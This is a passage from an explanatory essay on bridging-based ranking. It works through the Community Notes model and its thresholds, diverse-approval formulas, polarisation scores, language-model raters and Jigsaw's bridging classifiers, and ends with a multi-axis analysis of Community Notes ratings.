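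The computer minimises the squared errors of the predictions plus 0.15 times the square of each intercept and 0.03 times the square of each factor. This penalises intercepts five times as heavily as factors, so where either could explain the ratings, the fitted model attributes a note's success mostly to the factors, which represent viewpoint.

Suppose the global mean is 0.5, raters have intercepts of zero, and ten greens at +1 rate a new note helpful before any blue has seen it. To predict ratings of 1, the note's intercept and factor must add up to 0.5. The combination with the smallest penalty is an intercept of about 0.08 and a factor of about 0.42, so only a sixth of the greens' approval above the mean counts as general appeal. If ten blues at −1 then rate the note helpful too, the intercept rises to about 0.50 and the factor drops to zero. If the blues rate it not helpful instead, the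 intercept drops to zero and the factor rises to about 0.50.

The publication rule uses these two numbers. Bertani and colleagues report that a note counts as helpful if its intercept is at least 0.40 and unhelpful if it is at most −0.08. Notes in between stay unresolved, and readers don't see them. Andreou and Sirivianos add that the absolute value of a note's factor must be below 0.5. In the example of the ten greens, the note stays hidden until the blues approve of it too.

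The threshold applies to the intercept without the global mean. If the mean in the town were 0.5, the intercepts in the simplified model would be 0.215 for S1, 0.175 for S2 and 0.29 for S3, and none would qualify. Community Notes therefore sets an absolute standard, while a feed or a Polis report needs only a ranking. An absolute standard suits Community Notes because a platform can leave a misleading post without a note, whereas a feed always has to show something.

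The simplification also leaves out several checks made before or after the fitting. A note needs at least five ratings, a rater must have rated at least ten notes, and a filter removes raters whose judgements diverge systematically from the consensus. The filter probably removes some careless or hostile raters, but it may also remove honest dissenters. X runs further versions of the model for particular topics and groups of raters. Each version places viewpoints on a single line, a limitation that audits have examined.

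Konya and colleagues used a variant that includes a statement's lean in the ranking. They treated the intercept and factor as coordinates and selected statements close to the point with a high intercept (2) and a factor of 0 (no lean). With agreement coded as +1, disagreement as −1 and the global mean set to zero, S3 is 1.470 from this point, S2 is 1.651 and S1 is 1.657, so the penalty for leaning is just enough to put S1 last.

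### How much one side's support can make up for the other's

All these rules combine two percentages, and they differ mainly in how far a gain in one group can compensate for a loss in the other. Blair and colleagues describe a family of averages, called *p*-means, that makes this explicit. If the groups approve at rates *a*₁ and *a*₂, and the first group makes up a share *w* of the population, the score is

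*M*ₚ = (*w* × *a*₁ᵖ + (1 − *w*) × *a*₂ᵖ)^(1/*p*).

The designer chooses *p*. At *p* = 1 the score is the overall approval rate. As *p* falls, the less satisfied group counts for more, and as *p* approaches minus infinity the score approaches the minimum. (At *p* = 0 the formula is undefined, so the geometric mean *a*₁ʷ × *a*₂¹⁻ʷ replaces it.) The scores for the greens and blues, with *w* = 0.6, are as follows.

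| *p* | S1 | S2 | S3 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (overall approval) | 0.768 | 0.680 | 0.752 | S1 |
| 0 | 0.718 | 0.680 | 0.730 | S3 |
| −1 | 0.666 | 0.679 | 0.710 | S3 |
| −5 | 0.537 | 0.677 | 0.657 | S2 |
| −∞ (the minimum) | 0.450 | 0.650 | 0.600 | S2 |

Each statement wins for some value of *p*. More votes would make the percentages more precise, but the designer would still have to choose *p*. That choice depends on how much a minority's objection should weigh, so it is a value judgement, like the choice of weights on accuracy and trust.

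The rules also differ in whether they treat people or groups as equals. Under overall approval, each of the 500 votes has the same weight, so the larger group can outvote the smaller. The midpoint in the simplified Community Notes model gives each group half the weight, so one blue vote moves the score by 1/400 and one green vote by 1/600. Under the minimum, a group of 20 has the same power to block a statement as a group of 300.

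Equal weight for groups makes sense in negotiations between two peoples, where the smaller delegation would have little reason to attend if the larger one could outvote it. For a decision about parking, though, many of the 300 greens would probably find it unfair that their votes count for less. They could also object that the blues get extra weight just for being a group, which raises the question of who defines the groups.

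### Where the groups come from

If the town's software had divided the same voters into old and young, with their votes unchanged, and S1's 384 supporters were spread evenly between the two groups, 76.8% of each group would support S1. Its minimum would be 0.768, the highest of the three if the other statements' support were spread evenly too. The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that its measure can vary significantly with the choice of opinion groups.

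On Remesh, the organisers usually name the groups in advance, so they need to know where the important divide lies. Polis derives its groups from the votes, so it can discover a divide nobody expected, but the result depends on technical choices. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) questions two of them. Polis draws its map of opinions using principal components analysis, which was not designed for yes-or-no data, and it isn't obvious that the standard clustering method is a sound choice for helping people make sense of a debate.

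Blair and colleagues try to use many divisions of the voters instead of a single one. Each statement splits the voters into those who approve of it and those who don't. To score one statement, they take the split made by each of the others, measure how well the scored statement did in both camps, and average the results across the splits. Suppose four out of six people approve of one proposal and two approve of another. If one of those two and three of the remaining four support the first proposal, its approval rates in the two camps are 1/2 and 3/4. The minimum for this split is 1/2 and the product is 3/8.

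They prove that any scoring rule that meets three conditions must be an average of this kind. The rule has to ignore voters' names, and it has to give the same scores if every voter is duplicated. These two conditions are mild. The third is more restrictive. When two sets of statements with the same voters are merged, the new score must be the average of the old ones, weighted by the number of statements in each set. Someone who thinks a disagreement over war should count for more than one over parking has reason to reject the third condition.

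One version of their measure, which Blair and colleagues call pairwise disagreement, is especially easy to interpret. For every pair of people who approve of a statement, it calculates the share of statements on which the two voted differently, then adds up these shares. A pair who differ on six statements out of ten contribute 0.6, and a pair who always vote alike contribute nothing. This closely follows the everyday definition of diverse approval because it directly counts how often people who approve of the same statement disagree on others.

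To see how much the choice of groups matters, Blair and colleagues compared the measures using surveys that let voters at French presidential elections approve of any number of candidates. In 2007, the centrist François Bayrou had the highest approval, 47%, and his supporters came from across the political range. Pairwise disagreement and the averaged minimum both ranked him first of the 12 candidates. The Polis product ranked him eleventh and put Laguiller first, though her support was more concentrated. Blair and colleagues attribute this to the particular clusters the algorithm had found. In the 2002 data, the Polis product and the averaged minimum agreed on the winner, so the failure isn't inevitable, but a user of the software would have no easy way to tell when it had happened.

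The product was also more sensitive to missing votes. Blair and colleagues deleted part of the French data at random and checked whether each measure still gave the same ranking as with all the votes. Their own measures stayed stable, but the Polis product became noticeably less reliable when less than half the votes remained. When they imitated the way Polis chooses which comments to show, the product's ranking at low levels of data ran opposite to its ranking on the full data. In the real Polis consultations they used, participants had cast a median of 15.5% of possible votes.

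This is a serious warning, but the test used elections with 12 and 16 candidates, and the researchers clustered the voters once, whereas Polis updates its clusters as votes arrive. The test also measured only whether each formula gave consistent results, and a perfectly consistent formula can still rank statements in an order unrelated to understanding or trust.

### Statements that everyone likes

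Suppose someone in the town adds a fourth statement, S4: "Puppies are nice." 97% of greens and 96% of blues approve of it. Its overall approval is 96.6%, its minimum is 0.96, its smoothed product is 0.92 and its appeal in the simplified factor model is 0.965. It comes first under every rule and for every value of *p*. With a global mean of 0.5, it would be the only one of the four statements to pass the Community Notes threshold.

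Learning this doesn't help anyone in the town understand or trust an opponent better. The rules give different results for S1, S2 and S3 because they treat unequal support differently, but they agree on S4 because its support is almost equal and almost complete. Choosing a better formula from the same family won't help. Suppose a hard-won compromise on the high street got the same votes as S4 from the same people. Any formula that uses only votes and treats all statements alike must give the two statements the same score, because the table doesn't contain the information that distinguishes them.

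Real consultations produce less extreme cases. Blair and colleagues applied their measures to a Polis discussion of Seattle's $15 minimum wage, in which 339 people voted on 54 comments. The top comment under pairwise disagreement was that something needs to be done about income inequality and that the policy is a good, if imperfect, start. It had 72% approval, more than the other measures' winners, and took a cautious position that commits nobody to much. The top comment under the averaged minimum was sharper, that businesses shouldn't be able to pay less than a livable wage, and had 63% approval. The top comment under the Polis product was a worry that customers would go out less as prices rose, and had 59%.

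*Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) argues that meaningful consensus requires high approval on the issues that are salient in a discussion, and that wide approval of less relevant points should count for less. A designer could account for this by, for instance, asking participants how important each statement is to them. If 5% called S4 important and 60% called S2 important, multiplying these shares by the minimum scores would give 0.048 for S4 and 0.39 for S2. The multiplication is crude, and it would give a low score to a statement about a small minority's urgent problem, but it does take account of importance, which the agreement votes don't measure.

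Blair and colleagues suggest having moderators or a language model rate how substantial each comment is, so that splits over platitudes and off-topic remarks count for less when the software works out who usually disagrees with whom. This would improve the picture of the divide, but the designer would also have to apply such a rating to the comment being scored to keep "puppies are nice" off the top of the list.

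A related weakness is that the formulas score each statement separately, so the ten best-scoring statements might all say that the town needs safer crossings. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* therefore also measures the selected set as a whole, including the share of selected opinions that are redundant and the coverage gap, which is the distance between the least represented opinion and the selected opinion closest to it. An organiser could use these measures to leave room for a view that few people hold, which would not rank near the top on any score of diverse approval.

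### Reactions with two peaks

Some designers measure division directly and rank divisive items lower. If a post gets many very warm reactions, many very cold ones and few in between, a chart of the reactions has two peaks, which suggests the post has split its audience. Designers can compute this signal from the reactions to one post alone, whereas measuring diverse approval requires information about who usually disagrees with whom.

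Andreou and Sirivianos give a common formula for detecting two peaks, Sarle's bimodality coefficient:

*BC* = (skewness² + 1) / (excess kurtosis + 3(*n* − 1)² / ((*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)))

Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, excess kurtosis measures how heavy its tails are compared with a bell curve, and *n* is the number of reactions. With many reactions, the formula gives about 0.33 for a bell curve and 1 for two equal peaks at opposite ends. The usual cut-off is 0.555, roughly the value for reactions spread evenly over the scale.

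The formula is useless for the town's votes. For any set of yes-or-no answers, the coefficient comes to 1 when *n* is large, whether the split is 50 to 50 or 97 to 3, so S1 and S4 would look equally divisive. The formula needs graded reactions, and even then it can mislead. Suppose 100 people rate a post from 1 to 5, and 80 of them give it a 5, ten a 4, five a 3, three a 2 and two a 1. The ratings have a single peak, but they are so lopsided that the coefficient exceeds 0.8. A designer who relied on the cut-off would push down a post that nearly everyone liked. A classifier trained on charts that people have labelled as polarised or not might avoid this mistake.

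Even a perfect detector would leave other problems. A post that insults everybody can produce a single peak at the bottom of the scale, so the absence of division doesn't imply approval. We also can't tell from two peaks which people are in each. If half the greens and half the blues love a joke about a football club and the rest hate it, the town is split, but the split doesn't follow its political divide. The signal could help to filter out inflammatory posts, but it isn't a good substitute for knowing how each side reacted.

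### Scores for a whole population

Polarisation scores describe a population instead of an item, and a platform might use one to judge whether its feed is working. The simplest is the variance of people's opinions, the average squared distance from the mean. If ten people are at −1 on some issue and ten are at +1, the mean is 0, everyone is at distance 1 from it, and the variance is 1. If the first ten then move to +1, so that all twenty are there, the variance falls to 0, the best possible score.

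The twenty people now hold the same opinion, but the bridging goal excludes uniformity. The score would be just as good if the ten people at −1 had given up and left the platform. Conversely, if all twenty kept their opinions but learnt to trust each other and work together, they would have fully achieved the goal, yet the variance would still be 1.

Variance also captures little of the shape of the disagreement. With five people at −1.41, ten at 0 and five at +1.41, the variance is again about 1, although half the population is now in the middle. Researchers have devised scores that respond to shape, partly because a society with many different opinions has different problems from one with two hostile camps. Blair and colleagues describe a measure by the economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray (1994), which adds up the antagonism between every pair of people, on the assumption that antagonism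 grows with the distance between their opinions. But if everyone is at the same point, every distance is zero, so uniformity still gets the best score.

Researchers can compute similar scores from networks of interactions, but a score for how cleanly people divide into camps can improve while they judge each other more harshly. Bertani and colleagues studied how contributors to Community Notes rated one another's notes before and after the model replaced the majority rule. Their measure of how cleanly the contributors divided into two opposing groups fell from 0.740 to 0.649, while the share of interactions that were negative rose from 0.320 to 0.390. A platform that tracked only the first measure would have reported an improvement. The comparison is observational, and the system was also growing during those months, so the study can't establish that the new rule caused either change.

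## Using a trained model instead of a formula

The argument that a formula captures only part of bridging applies to formulas that a person can understand. One reply is to drop that requirement and let a trained model judge what counts as bridging. A large language model has learned patterns from an enormous amount of human writing, so it may be able to tell a gracious concession from a sneer even though nobody could write down a complete rule for doing so. Designers mainly use such models to predict how people would answer a survey question about a post, or to score the post's text for qualities such as curiosity, reasoning or contempt.

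### Predicting people's answers

A platform has to collect survey answers before it can predict them. Facebook, for example, has asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world (Jia, Lam and colleagues, *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, 2023). Engineers can train a model on a sample of such answers and apply it to posts that nobody has rated. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues, 2024) reports that many platforms optimise for survey outcomes in this way. It adds that answers to general questions about well-being seldom change during platform experiments, while a question about negative experiences on the platform in the past week can be much more informative. The designer needs a question narrow enough for a feed to affect the answers but broad enough to matter, since the model will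 miss whatever the question leaves out.

Surveys are expensive, so some designers have a language model supply the answers. Stray and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rate each post from 1 to 5 as the average Republican and the average Democrat would. A post qualified if both ratings were at least 3, and its chance of appearing rose with the lower of its two ratings. The team did not systematically validate the model's ratings. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) warns that models tend to give ratings near the middle of the scale when a prompt asks for a number directly. Since 3 was both the middle of this scale and the pass mark, a post that Republicans would rate 2 might have qualified.

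The "average Republican" is also a drastic simplification. If 60% of Republicans would rate a post 5 and the other 40% would rate it 1, the mean is 3.4 and the post passes, even though two in five detest it.

*Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) compares simulated answers about policy proposals with those of the real people the models were imitating. The two matched in only 51% to 57% of cases. A classifier could tell left-wing from right-wing people 67% of the time from the real answers, and 93% of the time from the answers of one model whose prompt stated each person's political position. Yet the average positions of the model's left and right were only 59% as far apart as in reality, so the answers within each simulated camp seem to have been far too uniform. A bridging score that relied on simulated answers could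 understate the divide and miss people who dissent from their own side. The models were fairly small, and larger ones may do better.

Accuracy can also vary between political groups. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025), simulated votes were most accurate for centre-left and progressive parties and generally least accurate for parties at the political edges. Accurate predictions for those edge parties are especially important for a bridging measure. Public consultations also raise a problem of legitimacy. Goldberg and colleagues warn that participants may feel disenfranchised if organisers fill in votes that nobody cast.

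### Scoring the text itself

To build a text scorer, a designer defines a quality, has people label examples of it, and then either trains a model on the labels or writes a prompt. The designer also has to choose a threshold or weight that turns the score into a decision. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, followed this process to add bridging attributes to Perspective, a service it had built to detect toxic comments.

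Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues (2024) describe in *Annotator in the Loop* how they produced some of the labels. They began with more than 20 candidate concepts and chose six after two pilot studies with online crowdworkers. Two groups of four annotators then spent ten weeks labelling 11,973 comments from news sites and met every week to discuss difficult cases. The table gives their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The crowd figures come from earlier labelling jobs in which raters worked alone.

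| Quality | What annotators looked for | Alpha, crowd raters | Alpha, discussion groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Specific or well-argued points, without disrespect | 0.314 | 0.435 |
| Curiosity | Attempts to clarify or to understand someone better | 0.193 | 0.625 |
| Compassion | Concern or support for other people's feelings | 0.217 | 0.442 |
| Respect | Courtesy towards views unlike the author's own | no data | 0.489 |
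| Alienation | Language that treats opponents as inferior or as outsiders | 0.309 | 0.544 |
| Moral outrage | Anger or disgust at people who break ethical standards | 0.300 | 0.532 |

Jigsaw fine-tuned PaLM 2, a Google language model, on these labels and on ratings of comments from other sites, including Reddit and Wikipedia. The resulting classifiers score each comment from 0 to 1 for each quality. A model card in *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* (2024) gives the example of "What did you mean by that?", which might score 0.8 for seeking understanding. That score means a reader would have an 80% chance of perceiving the comment that way, so the classifier is predicting people's reactions to the text.

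Jia and colleagues prompted GPT-4 instead of training a model. They started from eight anti-democratic attitudes that political scientists measure in surveys, such as partisan animosity and support for partisan violence, and adapted them to judge how much a post would promote each attitude in its readers. Two researchers rated 405 political Facebook posts from 1 to 3 on each attitude and added up the ratings, for a possible total of 8 to 24. The team then gave GPT-4 the same coding scheme, refined the prompts on about half of the posts and tested them on the other 200.

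Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, later used a simpler version in a field experiment on X. Their model counted how many of the eight attitudes each post expressed and flagged posts with at least four. This rule does not flag a post that openly supports violence against opponents but expresses only two of the other attitudes.

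### Agreement with human raters

On the total score, GPT-4 agreed well with Jia's coders, with a rank correlation of 0.75 and an alpha of 0.78, compared with 0.895 between the two coders. But agreement varied widely across individual attitudes. Alpha was 0.81 for partisan animosity and −0.09, slightly worse than chance, for support for undemocratic practices. Jia and colleagues attribute the weak results to rarity, since the coders had given 99% of the test posts the lowest rating on both that attitude and support for undemocratic candidates. GPT-4 matched the coders' ratings of support for undemocratic candidates on 97.5% of posts, but a program that always gave the lowest rating would have matched them on about 99%.

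Human raters run into the same problem. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of posts about American elections, raters agreed on 91% of their decisions about hate speech, but their mean Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance, was only 0.32. For sensationalism it was 0.23. It seems plausible that people find it easier to agree on which side a broadcast favours than on whether it is sensational. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026), GPT-4o placed news segments on a scale from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, and its scores had a correlation of 0.92 with human labels on 250 segments, although a correlation isn't directly comparable with a kappa.

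Raters from different groups can also disagree systematically. *Hope vs. Hate* (2025) asked Americans to identify positive and negative speech about LGBTQ+ people. Everyone labeled the same comments using the same guidelines, but Democrats and Independents agreed with each other more than either group did with Republicans. Models representing the three groups showed the same pattern, though they agreed with one another more than the people did. But in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, raters' politics were only weakly, though detectably, linked to their use of the label "conspiracy".

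These findings matter for Jigsaw's labels. Seven of the annotators answered a survey about themselves. Six described themselves as liberal, and the seventh preferred not to say. All seven lived in the Minneapolis–Saint Paul area. One commented that it was very difficult to stay unbiased about far-right politics. Discussion probably helped the annotators apply the definitions consistently, but some of their agreement may have come from a shared outlook. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues acknowledge the lack of political diversity and note that alpha doesn't measure the quality of the labels.

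A better model can't remove real disagreement among readers. A score of 0.5 for respect could mean that every reader is unsure about the comment, or that all greens find it respectful and all blues find it insulting. A designer could train one model for each group and use the lower of the two scores. This would be diverse approval with predicted perceptions instead of votes, and the designer would still have to choose the groups.

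### What the text adds to the votes

The strongest argument for these models is that they use information a table of votes doesn't contain. A classifier for reasoning could distinguish "Puppies are nice" from a hard-won compromise that received the same votes. A classifier for alienation could flag a popular post that mocks a small minority, even if the minority has too few voters to affect the count.

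Goldberg and colleagues also point to practical advantages. A text scorer needs no information about users, so it protects their privacy and suits small communities with little voting history. A platform can also say that it rewards curiosity, which is easier to explain than agreement between clusters found by an algorithm. This can make scoring by content more transparent than counting votes, provided the scores measure what their names suggest.

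Jigsaw's annotators judged comments without seeing what came before or after them. The words alone don't show whether "let's put this behind us" is a peace offering or an insult. A model given the whole conversation could do better, but its designers would need labels from people who had seen the conversation too.

### How the simplification moves into the rubric

Even a large model is often given a short definition as its target. In the coding scheme that Jia and colleagues gave GPT-4 for "support for undemocratic practices", a post gets a 1 if it contains no such support, no partisan name-calling and no emotion or exaggeration. It gets a 2 if it has name-calling or emotion but no support for undemocratic practices, and a 3 if it has all three features. An angry insult that has nothing to do with undemocratic practices therefore gets a 2. A calm post urging a party to ignore an election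 result fits none of the levels, although GPT-4 could probably recognise it as anti-democratic.

Adding more classifiers fills only some of the gaps. *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse* (2026) tried to use Perspective's attributes to identify intellectual humility, which is clearly relevant to mutual understanding, and found that the attributes "do not map neatly" to its definitions.

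To combine the scores for ranking, Stray and colleagues averaged the bridging attributes and, in one of their feeds, subtracted two groups of negative scores, each at half weight. This formula is easy to read, and its weights reflect a judgement about how much curiosity can make up for an insult.

### Errors, updates and appeals

A trained model can depend on the length of a comment without its users knowing, whereas in a formula they could see the term. Stray and colleagues dropped Jigsaw's classifier for nuance because it responded mostly to length, which they blamed on poor training data. They also dropped the classifiers for profanity, flirtation and sexually explicit language, which too often flagged constructive posts. An earlier study, *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), looked at comments that Perspective had scored as toxic but participants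 had not. Profanity accounted for 82% of them, including a harmless complaint about "Damn cultural colloquialisms". Perspective also missed some attacks on people's identity without obvious swear words.

Scores may change when a company updates its model, even if the rubric stays the same. Jia and colleagues found that GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 had comparable agreement with human coders, but models with similar average agreement can still rate individual posts differently. If two versions of a yes-or-no classifier each match human labels on 90% of 1,000 posts but make their mistakes on different posts, they disagree with each other on 200 posts. An author might find that a type of post that was acceptable last month now ranks lower in the feed, even though the published rules haven't changed. Jia and colleagues also ran GPT-4 with a setting that makes its output partly random, so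 the same post could get different ratings on different days.

All this makes decisions hard to contest. A participant in a Polis consultation can, in principle, recount the votes and repeat the calculation, but someone whose post a model scores 0.7 for alienation has no comparable calculation to check. For AI-written summaries in consultations, Goldberg and colleagues recommend an appeals body independent of the organisers, and the same would make sense for models that score posts.

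Publishing the rubric, the labelled examples and the thresholds would remove part of the problem by letting outsiders dispute the definition. Readers can see the gap in Jia and colleagues' rubric for undemocratic practices only because the rubric was published. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues have also released their labelled comments. Operators can keep using a date-stamped version of a model, rerun a fixed set of test posts before switching to a new one, and report agreement separately for each quality and each group of raters. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside trained networks, might reveal that a scorer relies on length or dialect. Jia's prompt requested a written explanation from the model, which gives a post's author something to answer but may not describe how the model arrived at the rating. Even with all these remedies, someone still has to decide whose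 perception of respect should count.

### How far the limit carries over

Some objections to readable formulas are much weaker against trained models. A short formula can't list every way of showing contempt or every setting that changes a phrase's meaning, but a model can learn many of them from examples. If the only obstacle were the number of rules a person can write down or follow, an unreadable model could largely overcome it.

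A trained model shares other limits with a formula. People who disagree about the relative importance of trust and accurate beliefs will also disagree about the labels and weights. The labels also record what annotators perceived in a comment, so even perfect predictions of them wouldn't show whether reading the comment made anyone trust an opponent more. A team could instead train a model directly on changes in attitude, but such data are very hard to get. In one of their experiments, Piccardi and colleagues studied 727 people and altered the feeds of some of them for a week to detect a change of about two degrees on the feeling thermometer. That change was an average over thousands of posts, whereas training a scorer would require estimates for many kinds of post.

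A trained model can probably cover more of the bridging goal than a readable formula, but nobody can tell how much more by inspecting the model. Its designers are less likely to notice an omission by reading the measure, so they depend even more on a clear statement of the goal in words and on independent tests.

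## Checking what a formula cannot represent: Community Notes

Outsiders can rebuild a readable formula, change one part and see what difference that makes, which is hard to do with a trained scorer. X publishes the code, notes and ratings for Community Notes, so researchers have been able to run such tests on a measure in daily use.

The relation model can represent only one line of disagreement, so it cannot record any other line along which people disagree.

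Suppose that half the greens and half the blues in a town trust health agencies and official statistics, and the rest don't. A note on vaccine safety convinces 90% of the trusting people in each party and 30% of the distrusting ones, so 60% of greens and 60% of blues rate it helpful. A note about a bus timetable also gets 60% from each party, but trusting and distrusting people are equally likely to rate it helpful. The two notes look the same on a line from green to blue, each with an appeal of 0.60 and no lean.

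A model with two axes adds a second term to the predicted rating, the rater's factor on the new axis multiplied by the note's factor on that axis. If trusting people are at +1 on the new axis and distrusting people at −1, the vaccine note gets a second factor of 0.30 and the timetable note gets 0. The model now represents the two notes differently, but both still have an appeal of 0.60, and Community Notes decides what to publish mainly by appeal.

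### Counting the axes

Andreou and Sirivianos refitted X's base model with two axes, using 212.9 million ratings that 1.07 million raters had given to 2.33 million notes by June 2026. Adding axes nearly always makes a model fit its own data better, even if the extra axes capture only noise. To find out how many axes the ratings support, they therefore hid 2% of the ratings, fitted models with zero to three axes to the rest, and tested how well each model predicted the hidden ones. The error in the table is the root mean squared error, the typical size of a miss on the scale from 0 to 1, with extra weight on large misses.

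| Axes | Error on hidden ratings | Improvement from the last axis added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3771 | – |
| 1 | 0.3085 | 0.0687 |
| 2 | 0.2899 | 0.0185 |
| 3 | 0.2892 | 0.0008 |

(The improvements are calculated from unrounded errors.) The second axis helps about a quarter as much as the first, and the third hardly helps at all. Over five random splits of the ratings, the gain from the second axis ranged from 0.015 to 0.030. The table uses a later release of 55.7 million ratings because X keeps only its newest release public, and the earlier, larger one was removed before the three-axis test was complete. On that earlier release, the second axis reduced the error from 0.2936 to 0.2784, so the result holds on both. Even with two axes, the typical error is about 0.29, more than half the distance between "helpful" and "somewhat helpful". The model leaves much of the variation in ratings unexplained,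 and some of that variation is probably noise.

As a check, Andreou and Sirivianos kept the record of who had rated which note but shuffled the rating values, which destroyed any pattern of agreement. Using two axes then predicted hidden ratings no better than using no axes, yet each axis still accounted for half of the variation in the note factors. So the evidence for a second divide in the real data is how well two axes predict hidden ratings, not the 43% of the variation that the second axis accounts for.

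An axis that improves predictions might still reflect only what the notes are about. To test this, Andreou and Sirivianos removed all notes on two topics (COVID and vaccines, and Ukraine and Russia) and learned raters' positions from eight other topics. They then held these positions fixed, fitted the notes on each missing topic to half of that topic's ratings, and predicted the other half. For COVID, the error was 0.3835 with no axes, 0.3348 with one and 0.2705 with two. For Ukraine, it was 0.3831, 0.3517 and 0.2822. The gain from the second axis vanished when they shuffled the raters' positions on it. A second axis learned from ratings of notes on topics such as elections and the climate therefore helps to predict how people will rate notes about vaccines. This is good evidence that the second axis describes the raters and not only the topics.

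### What the second axis might be

The fitting procedure doesn't label the axes, so Andreou and Sirivianos named them by looking at which topics' notes were far from zero. They interpret the first axis as left versus right, because notes on immigration and elections spread widely along it while notes on scams stay closer to the middle. They interpret the second as trust in institutions. On that axis, the average positions of notes on Ukraine (−0.195) and COVID (−0.194) are furthest from zero, while the average for immigration (−0.025) is near zero, and disputes about the war and vaccines are often about whether to believe official sources.

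That reading is plausible, but nobody asked the raters whether they trust institutions. Part of the variation on the second axis may be regional. X assigns raters to modelling groups by region, country or language, and these groups account for 7.1% of that variation among raters with at least 50 ratings. The transfer test doesn't confirm the label either, because the second dimension it recovered had an absolute correlation of only 0.26 with each of the two axes in the main fit.

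The axes also depend partly on a convention, because rotating a two-dimensional map of raters and notes doesn't change its predictions. Andreou and Sirivianos chose the rotation that makes notes vary most along the first axis, and this direction barely moved when they resampled the notes. Their choice is sensible, but another rotation would give axes that might deserve other names.

Raters are also distributed differently along the two axes. Among those with at least 50 ratings, positions on the first axis have two peaks, while positions on the second form a gradient. "Both sides" has a fairly clear meaning for left and right, but a designer would have to decide where to divide a gradient of trust.

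### Notes that both parties like equally

To see which notes the missing axis affects, Andreou and Sirivianos took the fifth of notes that divided raters least on the first axis and grouped them by their distance from zero on the second. Among notes with at least 100 ratings, X had published 71.5% of the group nearest zero and 11.7% of the group furthest from it. Without that minimum, the shares are 45.8% and 2.7%. This second comparison exaggerates the effect of division on the second axis, because notes further from zero get fewer ratings and X seldom publishes notes with few ratings.

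Adding a second axis to X's model would not get these notes published if the publication rule stayed the same. The rule uses the note intercept, which is lower for these notes in both of the study's fits. From the group nearest zero to the group furthest out, the average intercept falls from 0.793 to 0.581 with one axis and from 0.801 to 0.563 with two. These intercepts are on a different scale from X's own, so they can't be compared with its threshold of 0.40. X's separate limit on a note's lean probably isn't what keeps the notes unpublished, since notes that divide raters only on the second axis lean less than average in the one-axis fit.

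The vaccine note, for example, has an appeal of 0.60 with or without the second axis, because the distrusting people in both parties bring down the average. The one-axis model can't represent why the appeal is low, so it can't distinguish a note that everyone finds mediocre from one that many people in both parties find very helpful and many others reject.

Whether X should publish notes of the second kind is a value judgement. X could make its present rule stricter by requiring agreement on both axes, or more permissive by accepting agreement on either. Supporters of publication could point out that these notes have backing across party lines, and that withholding them leaves readers without corrections on subjects such as public health. Opponents could reply that people who distrust institutions are an important audience for these notes, and that a note they reject has not bridged the divide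 between them and people who trust institutions. Some of the notes may also be poor, but the ratings don't show which, and nobody has independently checked the notes for accuracy.

Political division still matters much more for publication. X published 18.3% of all notes with at least 50 ratings, compared with 9.5% of those that divided raters only on the second axis and 0.45% of those that divided them only on the first.

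### The same line in thirteen countries

Most notes concern the United States, and X's base model fits one line to ratings from all countries, so that line might suit other countries badly. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, examined this in 13 countries. Because contributors are anonymous, they studied the people whose posts had attracted notes. They inferred each person's politics from the members of parliament that person followed, and used an expert survey of parties to derive two scales, one for left and right and one for hostility to elites and institutions. They then measured how well a person's position on these scales predicted whether the notes on their posts fell above or below zero on the model's line. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

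| Country | Main national divide | Left–right scale | Anti-elite scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.822 |
| France | 0.775 | 0.787 | 0.589 |
| Argentina | 0.863 | 0.682 | 0.860 |
| Brazil | 0.831 | 0.726 | 0.552 |

A country's main national divide is the direction that best explains whom people there follow. The line that Community Notes learns matches this divide fairly well, with an average score of about 0.81 across the 13 countries, but the line's meaning differs between them. In France it is close to left against right, in Argentina it is much closer to attitudes towards elites, and in Brazil neither scale captures it well. In the United States the scales predict equally well, so we can't tell from the scores which one the line follows.

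This result favours X's design and is compatible with a second axis. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested whether the line matches the main divide, while Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether anything predictable remains after it. Andreou and Sirivianos suggest that the line partly matches the anti-elite scale because it combines two divides. But their model also pools all countries, so their second axis may partly separate countries with different main divides. Fitting two axes within each country would help decide between these explanations.

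One problem comes from the rule itself, so more axes would not solve it. During four recent national elections, X published a smaller share of election notes than of all notes from the same weeks: 6.9% against 14.7% in the United States, 8.2% against 10.9% in Britain, 12.8% against 16.8% in France and 8.6% against 11.9% in Germany. By comparison, it published 39% of American notes about scams. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti describe the low share of election notes as under-moderation by design, since a rule that requires approval across the main divide withholds notes on whatever the two sides disagree about, whether or not the notes are true. DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* describes a recent case, in which a false claim spread on X that one candidate had received none of the 24,000 votes in a batch of ballots. Users wrote about fifty notes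 to correct it, but X published none because raters did not agree.

How many notes the rule withholds also depends on the model penalizing intercepts five times as heavily as factors. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that this ratio is arbitrary, and that a different one could change the share of notes that appear to have consensus behind them.

### Too few ratings

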